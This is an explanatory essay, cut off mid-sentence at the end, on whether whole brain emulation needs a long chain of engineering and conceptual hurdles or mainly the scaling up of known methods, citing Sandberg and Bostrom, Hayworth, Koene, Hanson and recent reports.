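# Incremental progress toward brain emulation: a chain of hurdles or a single breakthrough

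## What brain emulation is and what counts as progress toward it

Whole brain emulation means building a computer model of an entire brain that behaves as the brain does because it works the same way internally. Science fiction usually calls it uploading. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap that grew out of a May 2007 workshop at Oxford University, set out the definitions that researchers still use. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) covered the same subject and estimated that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on it. Nobody has yet faithfully emulated any animal's brain, however small.

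Brains work through neurons, cells that pass signals to one another. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) describes this as a relay from sensation to action. A neuron collects signals through branching fibres called dendrites and sends its own signal out along another fibre, the axon. That signal is a spike, a brief, all-or-nothing electrical pulse. The axon meets other cells at junctions called synapses, where a spike makes the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. One neuron can be connected to thousands of others, many of them far away. The connectome is the complete map of which neurons connect to which, and at which synapses.

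The worm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, an adult fruit fly 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to the web edition of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025). Human neurons share some 100 trillion synapses, according to *The brain, solved* (Gawrylewski, 2026).

Even a perfect connectome would not fully describe a brain. Neurons use many different chemical messengers, and the effect of each depends on the receiving cell's receptors. Neuromodulators such as dopamine and serotonin also change how whole circuits respond. Jain and Lichtman point out that they often do so without altering any structure that a standard microscope can detect.

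### Emulation and simulation

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where an emulator lets software written for one machine run on another by reproducing the first machine's memory and processor operations. It does not reproduce the voltages inside the chips, because the software does not depend on them. Similarly, a brain emulation reproduces the internal causes of a brain's behaviour at some chosen level of detail, whereas a simulation only has to match the behaviour.

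Sandberg and Bostrom also define the difference between simulation and emulation mathematically. A system has state x(t) at time t, inputs I and outputs O. A rule f gives the next state, x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and another rule g gives the output, O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X and its own rules F and G. It is a simulation if, starting from a matching state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F is also the same rule as f when each state of the model is paired with exactly one state of the original. A model can match every output without being an emulation, because a suitable G can compensate for a wrong F.

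Taken strictly, the definition would mean that no brain could be emulated. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest that the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise already present in the brain, so that whatever the model does is something the original might have done.

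Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions closely, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentions, it will probably make up a memory. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the event or report having no memory of it. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain, so matching the writer on topics the diary covers is weak evidence that the model would match on anything else.

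The same researchers introduce the term "minimal brain emulation" to decide which models are candidates. According to the web edition, such a model must cover approximately all the neurons, follow an accurate synapse-level connectome, distinguish cell types, and run at the timescale of spikes. It must also use at least "point neurons", which treat each cell as a single unit without internal geometry. The main report counts a model as "whole brain" at 90% of the neurons; the web edition requires 95% of the neurons across 95% of the brain's volume.

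A model that meets these conditions is only a candidate. How closely it matches the animal must be measured separately, and a minimal emulation could match it poorly. The conditions also omit learning, neuromodulation and a body. In *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* (2025), Schons, the physician who led the report, prefers a stricter standard that includes all three, along with neurons divided into several compartments.

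Even the minimal standard excludes some impressive-sounding work. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University used a supercomputer with 14,000 graphics processors to run a model with 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. According to *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026), they extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show single cells. The model is not a minimal emulation because its connections are largely guessed.

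### From a living brain to a running model

Work on a particular brain starts while the animal is alive, because dead tissue does not fire. Researchers record activity with electrodes or with fluorescent proteins that make active neurons glow under a microscope. They can also switch chosen neurons on or off with light (optogenetics) and watch how the others respond, which shows cause and effect, whereas passive recording shows only correlation. The recordings help researchers set the model's parameters and later check the model. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90% of an animal's neurons simultaneously at the resolution of single neurons and spikes.

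After the animal dies, technicians fix the brain chemically to preserve its structure, remove it and cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick. They image every slice, usually with an electron microscope, because the thinnest axons measure around 50 nanometres and ordinary light microscopes cannot resolve them. Alternatively, expansion microscopy uses a swelling polymer to enlarge the tissue until a light microscope can resolve these axons. Dyes can then mark particular proteins, which an electron microscope mostly cannot show.

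The result is a huge stack of pictures. To find the neurons in it, software aligns the pictures and follows each fibre from one slice to the next. The software sometimes breaks one neuron into pieces or fuses two into one, so people look for these mistakes and correct them, which is called proofreading. Schons estimates that proofreading takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

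Next, researchers turn the map into a mathematical model. They represent each neuron as a formula that converts incoming signals into spikes, and the connectome determines which neurons receive each neuron's output. A simple formula, the integrate-and-fire model, adds up the incoming signals and fires when the total crosses a threshold. More elaborate formulas, in the tradition of Hodgkin and Huxley, track the channels through which charged particles enter and leave the cell. Both kinds have adjustable parameters, such as the strength of a synapse or the time a neuron needs to recover after firing. Even one digital neuron with a few synapses has hundreds of them. Researchers adjust the parameters until the digital neurons fire like the recorded ones. Where they have no recordings, they must infer the values from structure, which leaves many of them uncertain.

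Running the model means computing every neuron's next state, delivering the spikes, and repeating this for each small time step. For large brains, moving data between memory and processors takes more time than the arithmetic.

The last step is embodiment, which means connecting the model to a simulated or robotic body that supplies sensation and carries out movement. Without a body, the model produces no behaviour to compare with the animal's. The company Eon Systems says it has connected a fly brain model to a virtual body, according to Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* (2026). Differences between a model and its animal help researchers decide what to measure next, so in practice they repeat the whole sequence many times.

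### How much detail is enough

The sequence leaves open how fine the measurements must be. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven possible levels, adapted from a scheme by the workshop participant John Fiala. Each level from 4 to 10 adds detail to the one before it.

| Level | What the model represents |
|---|---|
| 1. Computational module | Information processing in the abstract, as in classic AI |
| 2. Brain region connectivity | Regions as functional units, with the links between them |
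| 3. Analog network population | Average activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4. Spiking neural network | Individual spikes and changing synapses |
| 5. Electrophysiology | Ion channels, currents and voltages across the cell membrane |
| 6. Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
| 7. Proteome | Concentrations of proteins and levels of gene expression |
| 8. States of protein complexes | How proteins fit together |
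| 9. Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell the complexes sit |
| 10. Single molecules | Positions and random behaviour of molecules |
| 11. Quantum | Quantum interactions within and between molecules |

Higher levels require less understanding of the brain but more computing power. A level 1 model would need little computing power, but its builders would have to understand what each part of the brain computes. A level 10 model would require little understanding beyond basic mechanics, but an enormous amount of data and hardware. In an informal poll at the workshop, most participants settled on levels 4 to 6. Two were more optimistic about abstract models, and two suspected that a first emulation might need elements of levels 8 or 9. The point neurons of a minimal brain emulation belong at level 4, the lowest level in the range most participants chose. Fiala thought that level 4 might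 capture what makes one brain different from another, but that fully describing what the neurons compute would probably require level 6 or finer.

All of this presupposes scale separation, the assumption that above some level of detail one can summarise the finer workings without losing what matters. Computers have this property, since a programmer can reason about bits and ignore the currents that carry them, but turbulent fluids do not, since predicting the large eddies requires following the small ones too. Whether brains have it is an empirical question. Sandberg and Bostrom cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced an animal's sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow into differences in behaviour. This makes very coarse models harder to believe in, but it does not refute scale separation at the level of neurons, since a level 4 model would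 include the neurons in question. If no suitable level exists short of the atoms, emulation is probably infeasible. Sandberg and Bostrom propose emulating a small piece of nervous system at several levels of detail to see how coarse the model can get before its function no longer matches the original's.

### Rungs of success

An emulation can also succeed to different degrees, which Sandberg and Bostrom rank in levels. The first level consists of a parts list, which records every kind of component and how it interacts with others, and a complete scan of one brain. The second combines the two into a brain database. Neither level is an emulation yet. The third is a functional emulation, which produces basic activity typical of the species, such as the slow waves of deep sleep. The fourth, a species-generic emulation, shows the full range of the species' behaviour and can learn as its members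 do. The fifth, an individual emulation, resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of its memories and skills; someone who knew the original animal should be able to recognise its emulation. Above that are three separate criteria: filling a person's social role, having conscious experience, and being the same person as the original. Sandberg and Bostrom set these aside as poorly understood and hard to test.

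From here on, "success" means the fourth rung, for whatever species is under discussion. The third is too easy, since a model can produce sleep-like waves and do little else. The fifth is what people usually mean by uploading, but it is unlikely to come first. Schons expects the earliest emulations to be generic because their builders will have to pool data from many animals.

Progress below the fourth rung still counts, but it is easy to misjudge. Zanichelli and colleagues note that the field has no standard way to evaluate its models, so projects can choose the measure that makes them look best. A popular choice is the number of simulated neurons. A better measure is how much biological measurement constrains a model. *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, in The Brighter Side of News, reports that a 2026 review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick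 proposes this standard. By this measure, a model of a well-measured worm can represent more progress than a human-sized network that relies heavily on guesses.

### Two kinds of hurdle, and a breakthrough

The remaining obstacles differ in kind. Proofreading is an engineering hurdle, because researchers know what a correct tracing looks like and how to produce one, but the work takes a great deal of labor. At 40 hours per neuron, proofreading the 70 million neurons in a mouse brain would take 2.8 billion hours. More money, more people or better software would all help directly.

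Deciding which biological details an emulation needs is a conceptual hurdle. Nobody knows whether a faithful model can leave out neuromodulators, glia (the brain's non-neuronal cells) or gap junctions (direct electrical links between neurons). Buying more microscopes won't settle this, because researchers don't yet know which details they need to capture. Sandberg and Bostrom expected extra funding to scale up scanning and computing fairly easily but to do much less to fill gaps in neuroscience. The answer to the conceptual question also affects the engineering, which will be more expensive if hundreds of different molecules matter, a possibility Schons raises.

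A breakthrough here means one discovery or invention that removes most of the remaining difficulty at once. People in the field use the word more loosely. Schons, for example, applies it to PATHFINDER, a neuron-tracing tool from Google Research that cuts human proofreading by a factor of about 80. That is a remarkable gain for one stage, but even if it held for every neuron in a mouse, 35 million hours of proofreading would remain, and recording and modelling would be no easier. A stronger candidate, so far hypothetical, is a reliable method for working out how each neuron behaves from a scan of dead tissue. The scan would still need funding, but researchers could skip recording every neuron in a large living brain, which Zanichelli and colleagues expect to remain out of reach for the foreseeable future.

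For any single brain, researchers must follow the steps of the pipeline in a fixed order, since they can trace neurons only after imaging the tissue, but the technologies for those steps need not be developed in that order. Sandberg and Bostrom found few cases in which work on one capability had to wait until another was complete, though they warned that slow progress in one area could hold back the rest. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the later project, states, however, that researchers must learn which structures are essential before they scale up to mammals. The disagreement is therefore about which engineering and conceptual hurdles remain before a human emulation, whether researchers must clear them one after another, and whether a single breakthrough could make most of them irrelevant.

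## The case for a long chain of hurdles

Many people who work on brain emulation expect it to take decades of cumulative effort in several fields. Their argument has four premises:

1. Emulating a brain requires several distinct capabilities.
2. These capabilities come from different disciplines.
3. Researchers cannot specify some of them until earlier work delivers results.
4. Much of the work takes years, however well funded it is.

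People who expect a long chain of hurdles conclude that no single discovery will be enough and that a human brain emulation is decades away. This conclusion depends on a premise they usually leave unstated, that each hurdle will take a long time to clear. If the hurdles were short tasks, a team could get through even a long list of them quickly.

All four claims are empirical. Hardly anyone disputes the one about disciplines, but the others could turn out false. A new method might make one of the capabilities unnecessary, the order of work might be less strict than it looks, or the work might go much faster than people expect.

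### Several capabilities from several disciplines

Zanichelli and colleagues list three capabilities: recording brain activity, mapping brain structure, and modelling the brain with both kinds of data. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* lists the same three, but it is not independent support because the institute's Anton Arkhipov co-wrote the report with Zanichelli. In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) divided the work into four technologies: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and an environment. They did not list recording from a living brain separately, but they considered the most uncertain technical factor to be whether anyone will develop tiny probes that can collect data inside one.

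A good enough version of one capability might replace much of another. For example, the hypothetical method for reading each neuron's behaviour from a scan would make recording a much lower hurdle. Researchers would still need some recordings to learn how structure predicts behaviour, because they would have to measure both in the same animals or tissue samples, though a small brain might be enough.

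The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) brought together thirty researchers from many disciplines, with talks ranging from synchrotron X-rays to the price of networking hardware. Specialists can work at the same time, but combining their results can cause delays. Koene (2012), in *Toward Tractable AGI*, gives the example of a molecular "ticker tape", a proposed method in which each neuron would record its own spikes in DNA. To read the tapes, technicians would extract the DNA from the cells, which destroys the tissue that an electron microscope would need to scan, so the two methods could not be used on the same brain even if each worked.

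Machine learning is a better reason to doubt that the disciplines must advance separately, since one general tool could speed up many of them. Niccolò Zanichelli told the 2023 workshop that it had already revolutionised connectomics, but he doubted that either static connectomes or recordings from brain implants would allow a detailed reconstruction of a human brain. Learning algorithms need examples of how structure relates to function, and datasets that combine wiring and activity from the same animal are exceptionally rare, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

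### Which questions have to come first

The claim about order carries most of the argument. It rests on the conceptual hurdle of deciding which biological details an emulation needs.

In *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* (2026), from MIT's McGovern Institute, Jeffrey Brown II, a doctoral student who builds AI agents for mapping brains, says there is no scientific consensus on what "good enough" means. Some of his colleagues think functional data suffice, while others insist on biophysical accuracy. Catherine Liang, another student at the institute, also calls the necessary level of detail an open question. At the 2023 workshop, Renaud Jolivet of Maastricht University complained that the other speakers had overlooked glia, whose role in computation no one has modeled well. Barry Bentley reported that in the worm *C. elegans*, only about 1% of neuron pairs with correlated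 activity are connected by a synapse. Two neurons can also be correlated through a third, so this is weaker evidence for signals outside the synapses than it seems, but it is still a reason to take them seriously.

Koene (2025) writes in *From Structure to Self* that the main challenge today is "functionalizing" connectomes, which means turning them into working models. Koene also writes that an emulation's intended use determines how detailed the data must be. A replacement for one damaged brain region may need different scans than a copy meant to preserve someone's sense of self.

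Zanichelli and colleagues recommend keeping detailed raw images from the first whole-brain reconstructions because nobody knows which details will matter. This only partly solves the problem, since an image holds only what the microscope could detect. If the types of receptor at each synapse turn out to be essential, ordinary electron microscope images will not show them, and the team will need another brain. Methods that label many proteins in the same tissue reduce this risk but don't remove it.

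Another objection comes from the forum post *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, which splits the problem into "two largely independent technical challenges". Scanning reads out the state of a particular brain, much as one might read the weights of an artificial neural network. Functionalization means learning the rules by which neurons compute and change. The post is right that people can work on both at once, because most of the work on faster scanning, such as speeding up microscopes, depends little on a theory of the neuron. But the scan has to contain whatever quantities the rules refer to, so researchers need to know which quantities those are before they can choose what to measure.

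### Hayworth: understanding before emulation

Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who builds machines for imaging brain tissue, gave a stronger version of the argument in a 2014 interview with Muehlhauser, *Ken Hayworth on brain emulation prospects*. He expects scientists to understand the brain deeply and at every level well before they have the technology to emulate a human brain.

Hayworth compares the problem to early aviation. Before aeroplanes existed, people could argue that heavier-than-air flight must be possible, if only by copying a bird's flapping. The argument was sound but of little use to the Wright brothers, who needed to understand lift, drag and thrust before they could build, test and improve a machine. In his analogy, modelling a brain in exact low-level detail is like copying the bird. Philosophers like the idea because it relies on the fewest assumptions, but an engineer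 wants to work from the field's best current theory.

According to Hayworth, such a theory must join four levels of description. The highest consists of philosophical theories of consciousness and the self. Below it are cognitive science's models of how people remember, reason and choose, then abstract neural networks, and finally electrical and molecular models of real neurons. Someone who knew only the lowest level would be like someone trying to explain Microsoft Word in terms of a computer's transistors without knowing what a memory buffer or a loop is.

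Hayworth considers the link between the cognitive models and the neural networks one of the weakest, and his own research tries to strengthen it. His preferred cognitive model is ACT-R, which represents thinking as if-then rules acting on stored symbols, with each rule taking 50 milliseconds. Muehlhauser pointed out that a handbook of cognitive neuroscience with more than 1,100 pages does not appear to mention it. Hayworth answered that ACT-R belongs to cognitive science and had 1,035 publications behind it, but agreed that most neuroscientists he had met had never heard of it. His general argument does not depend on ACT-R being correct, but the exchange suggests that joining the levels would be slow, since the people who study them seldom read each other's work.

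Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 report has a section titled "Little need for whole-system understanding", which proposes that a database of low-level facts and the local rules of change would be enough to emulate a brain. Hayworth grants that this could work in principle, but he predicts that neuroscience will advance so far in the meantime that nobody will need to copy a brain without understanding it.

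He illustrates the benefit with certain inhibitory neurons in the cortex, which are thought to limit how many of the main excitatory cells can be active at once. Hayworth doubts that a future emulation will model them in detail, because a programmer could enforce the limit directly. He admits that this looks risky. But the experiments that would show whether a shortcut is safe are much simpler than a human emulation, so he expects researchers to have the answers by the time they attempt one. (A model without these cells might fail the minimal standard of Zanichelli and colleagues, which requires nearly all the neurons.)

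The forecast would fail if parts of the brain are too hard to understand. *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, another forum post, argues that brains probably do some useful things in ways that are inscrutable for all practical purposes. It cites Adrian Thompson's 1996 work on electronic circuits that a computer evolved by trial and selection, which can work without following any design an engineer would recognise. If the brain has many circuits like that, there may never be a complete theory of it, and the copying approach that Hayworth considers unlikely would be the only one left. His experiments on shortcuts would still be useful, because they can show that a simplified circuit behaves wrongly even if nobody knows why the original behaves correctly.

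Hayworth called it "ludicrous" to expect significant progress toward human emulation within a decade or two, and twelve years later that looks right. The largest piece of human brain imaged in enough detail to show synapses is about a cubic millimetre, and the original release included only 104 fully proofread neurons out of some 16,000 cells. He was more hopeful about mice. He thought a funded project could, within ten years, prepare an entire mouse brain for imaging and build hundreds of cheap microscopes to examine any part of it, if software could trace neurons without human help. The McGovern Institute now puts a complete mouse map another 10 to 15 years away.

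### Koene: breaking the brain into pieces

Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who proposed the term "whole brain emulation" in 2000 and later founded the non-profit Carboncopies, attended the 2007 Oxford workshop, as Hayworth did. But he told Muehlhauser in another 2014 interview that the resulting report was not a roadmap. In his view, it dealt almost entirely with capturing the brain's structure and did not explain how to turn that structure into a working model. The missing part was system identification, working out what a component does by measuring how its outputs depend on its inputs.

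Engineers who do this treat the component as a black box and look for a transfer function, a formula that predicts its output from its inputs. Koene's 2012 paper uses the Volterra series as an example:

f(x) = H₀x + H₁x + H₂x + …

Hₙx = Σ h⁽ⁿ⁾(i₁, …, iₙ) · x(i₁) · … · x(iₙ)

Here x(1) to x(m) are the m most recent input values, and each index i runs from 1 to m. H₀ is a constant. H₁ gives each past input its own weight. H₂ gives a weight to every pair, so that two spikes close together can have more effect than they would separately, and H₃ does the same for triples. Researchers have to estimate the coefficients h from recordings, and the term of order n has mⁿ of them. With 100 input values, there are 100 first-order coefficients, 10,000 second-order and a million third-order.

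Because of numbers like these, Koene thinks it unfeasible to treat a whole brain as one black box. Suppose instead that the component consists of ten smaller boxes with ten inputs each. Each box has 1,000 third-order coefficients, so there are 10,000 in total instead of a million. To get this reduction, researchers must decide where to draw the boundaries, record enough at each box, and know from the connectome which boxes send signals to which. If the recordings are coarser than the boxes, many sets of coefficients may fit the data equally well, and nobody can tell which set is correct.

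Theodore Berger's laboratory built Koene's favourite example, a memory prosthesis for the hippocampus. Its model takes in spikes from one part of the hippocampus, CA3, and predicts the spikes that another part, CA1, should produce. The device then delivers those spikes by electrical stimulation. According to Discover's *Augmenting memory with a neuroprosthesis*, monkeys performed better on a memory task with this stimulation than with none. They also performed better than with scrambled stimulation, so the benefit came from the pattern and not merely from the current.

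This is good evidence that researchers can identify a useful function in a piece of mammalian brain without modelling every molecule, but weaker evidence that models of such pieces would work together as a brain. The living neurons around the prosthesis may compensate for its errors, whereas in an emulation the surrounding neurons would also be models with errors. Koene listed cumulative errors among the main problems in his talk at the 2023 workshop. He had earlier proposed testing this directly by separately identifying the parts of something small, such as a retina, and checking whether the assembled models reproduce the whole.

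Prostheses also give funders a reason to pay for a project that takes decades. They could help people with brain damage or paralysis, and they need most of the same recording tools as emulation. Each step would therefore be useful even if nobody ever emulated a brain.

Some steps have proved slow. Koene's 2014 list of next projects began with wireless implants such as "neural dust", tiny sensors powered and read by ultrasound. Zanichelli and colleagues report successful recordings from nerves and muscles in rodents, but it remains difficult to get the sensors into the target tissue and to separate the signals from large numbers of them. David Dalrymple, then at Oxford, told the 2023 workshop that he did not expect the approach to work.

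Koene's estimate for the fruit fly depended on progress of this sort. He said that if activity recording advanced as quickly over the next five years as connectomics had over the previous five, someone could reasonably propose a fly emulation project in about five to seven years, and the project itself would take eight to ten. He concluded that a first draft of an emulated fly brain was at least 15 to 17 years away, which means 2029 to 2031. Researchers have since completed the fly's wiring diagram but not its emulation. The condition about recording looks doubtful, because takeaways from the Foresight Institute's later question-and-answer session with Koene, *Neurotech BCI WBE QA with Randal Koene Carbon Copies*, describe high-resolution recording as lagging while structural mapping progresses extremely fast.

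Koene also wondered whether a human emulation would differ from a fly emulation in anything but scale. If scale is the only difference, the conceptual hurdles all come early, and the work after the fly is a very large engineering project. Hayworth's four levels make this less plausible, since emulating a fly would reveal little about language or a human sense of self.

### The detail-first strategy

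Zanichelli and colleagues propose the current version of the incremental view, which they call a "detail-first" strategy. They want researchers to start with the worm, the larval zebrafish and the fruit fly, and to record activity, map wiring and identify molecules in the same individual animals. Combining data from different individuals would introduce errors, since even genetically identical worms differ in some of their synapses. With all these data from one animal, modellers could leave the gap junctions out of a model, for example, and see whether its predictions get worse.

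Researchers would also learn from the small animals how to infer function from structure. In mammals, they would have to use rules learned from flies and fish to make up for very incomplete recordings of brain activity. The report nevertheless predicts that structural maps of large brains will become feasible, because technicians can take as long as they like to image a preserved brain.

The strategy is not entirely a chain. Other teams would work on mammals at the same time, by making brain mapping cheaper and designing computers with enough memory. Only the decision about what to put into a mammalian emulation has to wait.

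They also point to early attempts to model the worm, which had a wiring diagram but lacked the tools to record from most of its neurons or to stimulate them selectively. The report attributes the limited results largely to this lack of tools. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the McGovern Institute, concludes from these attempts that wiring alone does not contain enough information. He would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves, and he considers the worm the most promising animal for this work.

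In 2014, Koene objected that the worm's neurons do not spike (a few do, according to Zanichelli and colleagues) and that each does a sophisticated job of its own, so the worm is more like a collection of 302 brain regions than a small human brain. He preferred the fly, which can see and walk.

The main weakness of detail-first, as his objection suggests, is that its lessons may not transfer. A detail that makes no difference in a fly could be essential in a mouse. Researchers would then have to repeat some experiments at each new scale, in animals where the measurements are harder. That would lengthen the chain and make the small animals less useful as a guide. Nobody yet knows how serious the problem is, because there is no faithful emulation of any animal to transfer lessons from.

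Koene's 2012 paper also argues for starting small because researchers often cannot tell which difficulties are serious without working through the entire process, which is practical with a small system. Some of the work needs no animal. NETMORPH, a program Koene helped develop, grows virtual brain tissue whose structure and behaviour are known exactly, so researchers can check whether their methods recover them correctly. One group at the 2023 workshop proposed to find the simplest set of neurons that stores a memory, emulate it, verify that the memory survived, and then try more complex systems. Participants voted the proposal into second place, which came with a $2,000 grant.

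In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) proposed using functional tests to guide how much detail to include. Researchers could then use experiments to answer the vague question of what "good enough" means, although someone would still have to choose the tests.

### Why decades

None of this shows how long the work must take. The best evidence that it will be slow is the time comparable work has taken. According to the McGovern Institute, mapping a fly's brain, about the size of a poppy seed, took hundreds of scientists six years, even with AI tools and volunteer proofreaders. The best evidence that it could go faster is PATHFINDER, the neuron-tracing tool, which greatly sped up proofreading in a single step. If gains like that become common, estimates based on past projects will be far too long, at least for the engineering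 hurdles.

Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, told the 2023 workshop that uploading a human brain within five years was possible. He argued that transformers, the type of neural network behind large language models, could learn the "structural language" of the brain, and that scanning every synapse would take a year and cost less than $100 million. The scanning estimate is hard to accept if the work is done with electron microscopes. By the 2025 report's figures, imaging a human brain in ten years would take about 30,000 of them at current speeds. Doing it in one year would take 300,000, which leaves about $330 per microscope in McIntyre's budget.

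A different method might do better. Logan Collins of Washington University suggested at the same workshop that one purpose-built X-ray beamline could image an expanded human brain in about a year. His example used 300-nanometre voxels (three-dimensional pixels) and fourfold expansion, so each voxel would span 75 nanometres of the original tissue. That width is still greater than that of the thinnest axons, and Collins acknowledged that tracing might require finer and slower imaging. McIntyre also wanted to work on simpler brains before a human one. He accepted the order of the steps but disagreed about how long they would take.

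Someone can believe there are many hurdles without believing that emulation is very distant. Eth and colleagues considered four scenarios for the half-century to 2063 and judged the most likely to be one in which human emulation succeeds and people use it in moderately cooperative ways. They were about as unsure whether the culture around the technology would become cooperative or competitive as they were about the probes.

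The six McGovern researchers are divided on whether consciousness could be transferred to a machine, and they are not a representative sample, since five of them belong to two laboratories. Ila Fiete, who leads one of these laboratories, thinks it could be possible. She points to early studies that combined machine learning with existing knowledge of circuits to infer what individual neurons do. The challenge, she says, is to extend this to a whole brain, where nobody knows what most of the circuits do. Alan Jasanoff finds it hard to imagine how the transfer could be done at present. His main difficulty is explaining why people have experiences at all, even given a complete map of the neurons. Caitlin Lienkaemper doubts that any measurement of consciousness could be trusted and feels that she is her body as much as her thoughts. These are serious reasons to doubt that a person could survive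 as software, but they have much less bearing on whether anyone can build a species-generic emulation, which is what success means here.

Alstott (2014), in *Will We Hit a Wall?*, suggests that even careful forecasts may be too early because emulation depends on a network of technologies and most forecasts consider only some of them. If one of the others develops slowly, it can delay emulation, even if it didn't look important beforehand. For example, a forecast based on progress in microscopes and computers will miss a delay caused by the lack of a good way to stain an entire brain.

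## The case that known methods only need scaling up

Sandberg and Bostrom made the best-known case that emulation needs no new theory. They called it a formidable engineering and research problem, but one with a well-defined goal that people could apparently reach by extrapolating current technology. Bostrom (2014) wrote in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that copying a brain would require very sophisticated technologies, "but no new deep theoretical breakthrough". On this view, much work remains, but researchers already know roughly what the tasks are and can finish them by making existing methods faster and cheaper and using them on a larger scale.

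### Parts and local rules

The view rests on the hypothesis that a database of low-level facts and a set of local update rules would be enough to emulate a brain. The rules give the next state of each part from its present state and the signals reaching it. In Sandberg and Bostrom's formal definition, the database supplies the starting state x(0), and the local rules, applied to every part at once, together make up f, so nobody has to work out f for the brain as a whole.

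They distinguish knowing how a piece of cortex is organised and responds to signals from knowing why it is organised that way. Some neuroscientists suspect, for example, that synchronised rhythms help the brain bind separate features into a single concept. If so, and if the rhythms arise from the properties of neurons and their connections, an accurate model of the neurons will produce the rhythms too, even if its builders have never heard of the theory. The builders could know every part without understanding how the parts produce intelligence or consciousness.

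The hypothesis is more modest than it sounds, because Sandberg and Bostrom also write that emulation "cannot be achieved without some functional understanding". Builders need theories to recognise which data are relevant, and some knowledge of higher-level phenomena to test the result. Sandberg and Bostrom expected that when the first emulation arrived, scientists would broadly understand many low-level processes but still be far from a full theory of the mind. Hayworth expects deep understanding to come first, so he disagrees with them mainly about how much theory will exist by then.

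### Porting the software

Robin Hanson, an economist who took part in the Oxford workshop, explained the idea to Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* by comparing it to running an old program on a new computer. Someone could watch the program, guess how it works and write a new one that does the same thing. Or they could write an emulator, which requires understanding the old machine but not the program. Hanson thinks people could port a brain in the same way. They would need to know how each type of cell processes signals, but not why this works at higher levels of organisation.

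*Could a neuroscientist understand a microprocessor?* (2016) describes how the Visual6502 team copied the 6502, a processor used in an early Atari game system. The team exposed the silicon, photographed the surface and the layer beneath it, and traced about 20,000 components as polygons. They worked out the circuits from where the polygons touched and built a model of every transistor. The model runs the original Atari games, although nobody had to study the games to build it.

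Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording then examined the simulated chip with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. In one test they disabled transistors and checked which games still ran. According to Communications of the ACM, 1,560 of the 3,510 transistors they monitored were necessary for all the games and 186 for only one game, but none of them defined a particular game. The tests didn't reveal the chip's algorithms, even though the researchers had an accurate copy of the chip and complete access to it.

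This is good evidence that someone can emulate a system without understanding what it computes. But the Visual6502 team had two advantages that brain researchers lack. They already knew how a transistor behaves, and their photographs showed everything the model needed, because the chip's components form circuits in only a few simple ways. An electron microscope image of a synapse leaves out most of the molecules that determine its strength.

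In *Your mind will not be uploaded*, the physicist Richard Jones rejects the analogy itself. He points out that engineers designed chips to have a clean digital layer. Transistors have sharp thresholds, so small physical differences between them do not change the logic. Evolution had no reason to give brains such a layer, and the information in a brain keeps changing the hardware as synapses strengthen, weaken and form new connections. Jones considers the molecule the basic unit of biological information processing. A protein can act as a logic gate because its behaviour depends on whether other chemicals are present, and cells processed information this way long before there were neurons. He concludes that a true simulation would have to work at the molecular scale, which is beyond any foreseeable computer.

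Hanson's *Reply to Jones on Ems* ("em" is his word for a brain emulation) answers that evolution also builds in modules. The body has one main type of muscle and one main blood system, each serving many purposes. Engineers have built working replacements for many organs, such as bones and ears, without modelling them molecule by molecule. Hanson also argues that any system that processes signals must keep them mostly separate from the rest of its physics, or irrelevant disturbances would spoil the output. An emulator therefore needs to reproduce only the important signals and the way each part turns inputs into outputs. As evidence, he cites the 200,000 people who use artificial ears.

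Hanson is right that the role of molecules in the brain doesn't prove that an emulation must simulate them. Transistors work by moving electrons, but nobody has to simulate electrons to run an Atari game. Jones would also need to show that no summary of the molecules, such as their concentrations, is good enough. But Hanson's argument only makes it likely that an adequate summary exists. It doesn't identify which one, and the important signals might include hundreds of chemicals. Artificial ears are also an easy case, because engineers know what the input means and the living brain can learn to interpret an imperfect device.

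### A measurable goal

Sandberg and Bostrom contrasted emulation with AI, where they saw no clear way to tell how far away success was. For emulation, a forecaster can pick a level of detail, work out the scanning resolution, storage and computing power it requires, and extrapolate current trends to estimate when a project could first afford them. Repeating this for several levels gives a range of dates. Nobody could do the same for AI in 2008, because nobody knew what an intelligent program would consist of.

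Some of the quantities are easier to track than others. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron fell from $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. Sandberg and Bostrom thought computing was the easiest area to forecast, since a mass market pays for it. They put extracting functional information from images among the hardest, since it depends on a few researchers with little commercial support.

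A larger problem is that such numbers measure the ingredients of an emulation and may reveal little about whether it will work. In 2009, a post in The New Atlantis criticised claims that an IBM simulation had matched a cat's brain. By simplifying the model neurons further, the post argued, the team could have simulated more of them and called the result "human-scale", and the label would have meant just as little. The post listed four questions that anyone who treats the mind as software has to answer:

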